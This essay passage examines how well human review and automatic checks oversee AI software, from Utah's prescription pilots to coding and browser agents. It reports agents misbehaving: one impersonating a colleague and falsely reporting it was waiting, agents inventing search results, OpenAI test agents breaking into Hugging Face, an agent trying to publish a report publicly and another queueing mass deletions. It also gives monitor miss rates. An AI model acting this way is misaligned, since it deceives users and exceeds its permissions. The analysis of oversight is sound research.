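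Random sampling works better against faults that nobody would otherwise notice, because the reviewer also checks items that have caused no complaint. It also continues after the release is over. Suppose a doctor reviews 50 out of every 1,000 prescriptions each week and recognises every wrong one she sees. If a new fault causes errors in 20 prescriptions a week, she has a 64 percent chance of seeing one in the first week, and on average about 31 wrong prescriptions go out before she finds the fault. If it affects only two a week, it lasts more than ten weeks on average, but only about 21 go out. That many errors may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

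A sample also has to cover the different kinds of case. Accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ on how many cases doctors check first. The draft agreement says the first 250 patients, which would average little more than one patient per drug. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, says the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

### Five hundred acne prescriptions

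Utah's acne pilot with Nolla Health combines several of these substitutes. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments. A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Suppose the doctor finds no errors in the first 100. The software might still have an error rate *p* above zero and have been lucky. The chance of a clean run of *n* prescriptions is (1−*p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which error rate would make such luck as rare as one time in 20:

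(1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Prescriptions without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong prescriptions in 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

So after 500 prescriptions without an error, Utah could not rule out 600 wrong ones in the next 100,000. That is the upper limit, and the true number might be far lower. A single error in the 500 would raise the limit to about 900. An error seems fairly likely, because Doctronic's doctors objected to about one in eleven of the renewals it recommended.

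The arithmetic also holds only if the doctor catches every error. If she catches four in five, the limit after 500 clean reviews rises from 0.6 to 0.75 percent. She may catch fewer, because she sees the software's choice before making her own. A better test would have her choose a treatment for some patients without seeing what the software chose.

Six hundred errors in 100,000 might still be fewer than doctors make. None of the three stages measures how often doctors working alone prescribe the wrong acne treatment, so even a run with no errors would not show whether patients were safer than before. MASAI could test this because half the women were screened under the old system.

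More patients would narrow the range, but past reviews cannot reveal a fault introduced later, however many there are. Suppose the company updates the software after the 500th patient, and the new version misreads one answer on the questionnaire. Doctors reviewed only the old version's prescriptions, so finding the fault depends on the weekly sample, the pharmacist and the patients.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) provides some protection against this. During the 12-month pilot, Nolla must have an effective plan to monitor and reduce known and potential risks. It must also use checks, where applicable, to verify the integrity of its software. These can show that nobody has corrupted the program, but not that an intended change was right. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the software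 causes, which gives it a reason to look for faults. However, a patient can sue only after she has been harmed and knows why.

Utah could also restart the count after each important change to the software, so that a doctor would have to approve the next 100 prescriptions before they went out. That would almost always catch a fault affecting one patient in 20, provided the doctor recognised it, but would catch a fault affecting one patient in 1,000 only about a tenth of the time. If Nolla made such changes every week, a doctor might have to keep approving prescriptions indefinitely.

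Swedish hospitals will face the same problem when they replace the software. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara with one make of scanner, and a newer version could have faults that did not appear in the trial. But a radiologist will still look at each scan, whereas doctors won't see most of the prescriptions in the final stage of Utah's pilot.

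## Does the evidence carry over to AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Utah's renewal software makes one decision per patient, but an agent asked to fix a billing program may read twenty files, change five of them and run the program before a person checks any of its work.

Much of the earlier evidence applies directly. The people who check agents get bored, and they tend to follow a machine's output. Companies also run many copies of the same model, so the copies can share a fault. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported the following month that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they had been in contact, so they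 may have influenced one another as well as sharing the same tendencies.

An AI agent builds later steps on earlier ones, so a single mistake can spoil the rest of the job, whereas a dispensing robot's wrong bag doesn't affect the next bag. But an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which a robot with the wrong tablets in a slot cannot do.

### Ten steps and a hundred

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *N* steps without an error is *p*ᴺ.

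| Error rate per step | Jobs with an error after 10 steps | Jobs with an error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 99% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would make an error in most hundred-step jobs. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is only a starting point for estimating how often jobs fail, because an agent that repairs its errors can still succeed.

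They illustrate this with made-up numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 5 percent of runs are clean after 100 steps, as the simple product predicts. If it has a 25 percent chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60 percent are clean. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to the outcome of long jobs.

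The simple product can also overstate the chance of success, because one error may make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a test of an agent running on GPT-4, an old model. Its edits to programs eventually worked 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Hard tasks might explain part of the drop, since they would cause both the first failure and the next.

Attempts to fix an error can also multiply it. If an agent makes a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. In one 2026 test, simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53 percent of trials. In another, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent when each request carried a code that let the receiving system recognise repeats.

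### Where the errors enter

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person asked to approve the renaming would probably have refused, but one asked to approve any single turn after that would have seen little wrong with it.

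Wang and colleagues use this run as an example and examine 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They had the AI model Claude read each run in full and record where the error began. The median error began 18 percent of the way through, and usually about two-thirds of the run passed before it showed. In 42 percent of runs the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information, and in 26 percent it invented something, such as the result of a search it never ran.

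In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief. These figures don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample includes only failed runs.

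Claude also judged which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed 74 percent of the errors, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67 percent, and human review 33 percent. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others it would have repeated its bad plan.

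Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the percentages are estimates. The runs had no human reviewers, and almost none involved a system that other people used, so they are weak evidence about what a person could have stopped. Human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the starting point Claude identified was within one step of theirs in 59 percent of those cases.

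### Teams of agents that checked less

The independent judge could be another agent, but using a team of agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will judge independently. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either a single agent or a team of nine wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All nine agents ran on the same model.

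The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, because catching 95 percent of cases among the test patients would have cost about $1,445 per patient even with perfect selection. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to miss. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability.

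In the teams, each coding agent wrote one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, and when an agent did see patients being missed, it often didn't act because the problem was outside its part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the difference.

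This resembles the social shirking that Sagan described among guards, but agents aren't trying to save effort. They have learned in training to keep to their assigned task, which is usually sensible.

Giving agents group chats and having them review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and an AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

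### Pausing for a person

Many organisations stop their agents early so that a person can check the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of 60 systems in use or on trial, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Developers restricted their agents partly because they had no quick way to tell whether the work was right. Mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance, for example, might show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The survey dates from 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks, so the share may be quite different now.

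How much these pauses help depends on the share of faulty work the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of its steps, and a person reviews its work after every ten steps and has it correct any errors she finds. Without her, 63 percent of hundred-step jobs would contain an error. That share would fall to 18 percent if she caught 80 percent of the faulty ten-step batches, but only to 45 percent if she caught 39 percent of them.

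The 39 percent comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden mistake in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the mistake, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

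In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check beyond running the required test, but often in the wrong way. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a member's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task might not. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the mistake in only about half of all cases, and they misread it in five of those. Programmers have to work out what to compare, whereas a pharmacist in the Michigan trial had a photograph of the right tablet to compare with the vial.

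Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. The share fixed also varied by task, from 8 percent in the hardest to 75 percent in the easiest, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different average.

A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If alertness does fade this way, the problem could be worse with a good agent, whose users would see far more than one success in a row.

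Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The agent had written the log itself, so the log could not independently confirm the order.

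The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Why people check less

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring while their agents worked. They did most of their visible checking afterwards, although they also tried to prevent problems beforehand by restricting the agents' settings and planning the work with them.

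Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is understandable, because an agent can produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who use agents have two jobs at once, doing their own work and supervising the machine. It also extends Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to people who supervise agents. The paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the claim on agents directly, but the gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that losing these skills would matter.

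Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people understand again what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills up. These measures would use some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Is an approval prompt a real check?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Supporters of such prompts point out that some actions can't be undone, so reading the log the day after an agent deletes a database is too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has to check an action that matters before it happens, and needs an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to judge them as they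 happen.

Opponents say people soon approve by habit. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026) quotes the interview in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and points out that Amazon sells AI services, which customers can expand faster without human approvals. Brandwine would instead limit what each agent may do, log its actions under its own identity, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the results.

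Anthropic also has a commercial interest, but it has published figures. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and approving them is correct, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve by habit.

An experiment described in the same article is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and at some point replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that reviews each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

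Removing a check that catches 13.6 percent of errors lets 16 percent more through, but replacing it with one that catches 89 percent cuts the number getting through by about seven-eighths. Keeping the testers as well would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If people and the automatic check made independent mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

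The testers worked in a test environment and would probably have been more careful with their own files. The automatic check may also do worse in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that the check may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

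The automatic check also introduces a new way for one fault to affect many customers. If 1,000 customers' agents attempted the same harmful command, the testers' figures suggest that about 136 customers would refuse it, and some might report it. If the automatic check wrongly classified that command as safe, it could let all 1,000 through. But a customer's refusal protects other people only if somebody collects the reports.

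People may be more useful when they review an agent's plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, but the rejections suggest that they read plans. Users also see the plan early in the task, and Wang and colleagues found that many errors enter at that stage. However, the agent may not follow the plan. A study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

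### Near misses at Anthropic

In some cases from Anthropic's own use of agents, an automatic check acted before a person did. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. Another agent, deep into a long session, tried to stop programs across about 2,000 parts of the company's computing system and had queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automatic check flagged those commands before they ran.

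In both cases nobody had to approve the command first, and the automatic check worked. But Anthropic chose these cases for an article promoting the feature. Its internal log also includes failures. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person had approved that deletion.

The company also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This fits the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

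A person may also arrive too late. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's response to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, predicts that companies will let agents deal with computer outages and call people only when the agents are stuck. This will probably work in most cases, but the agents' repairs could make an outage worse. The people who take over would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

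This is a prediction, but the pilots of Air France 447 faced a similar handover. Companies could reduce the risk by making an agent stop and call someone after a few failed repairs. Claude Code already has a similar rule for blocked commands, and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But the automatic check may allow every command in a repair that makes an outage worse, so the limit would have to count failed repairs as well.
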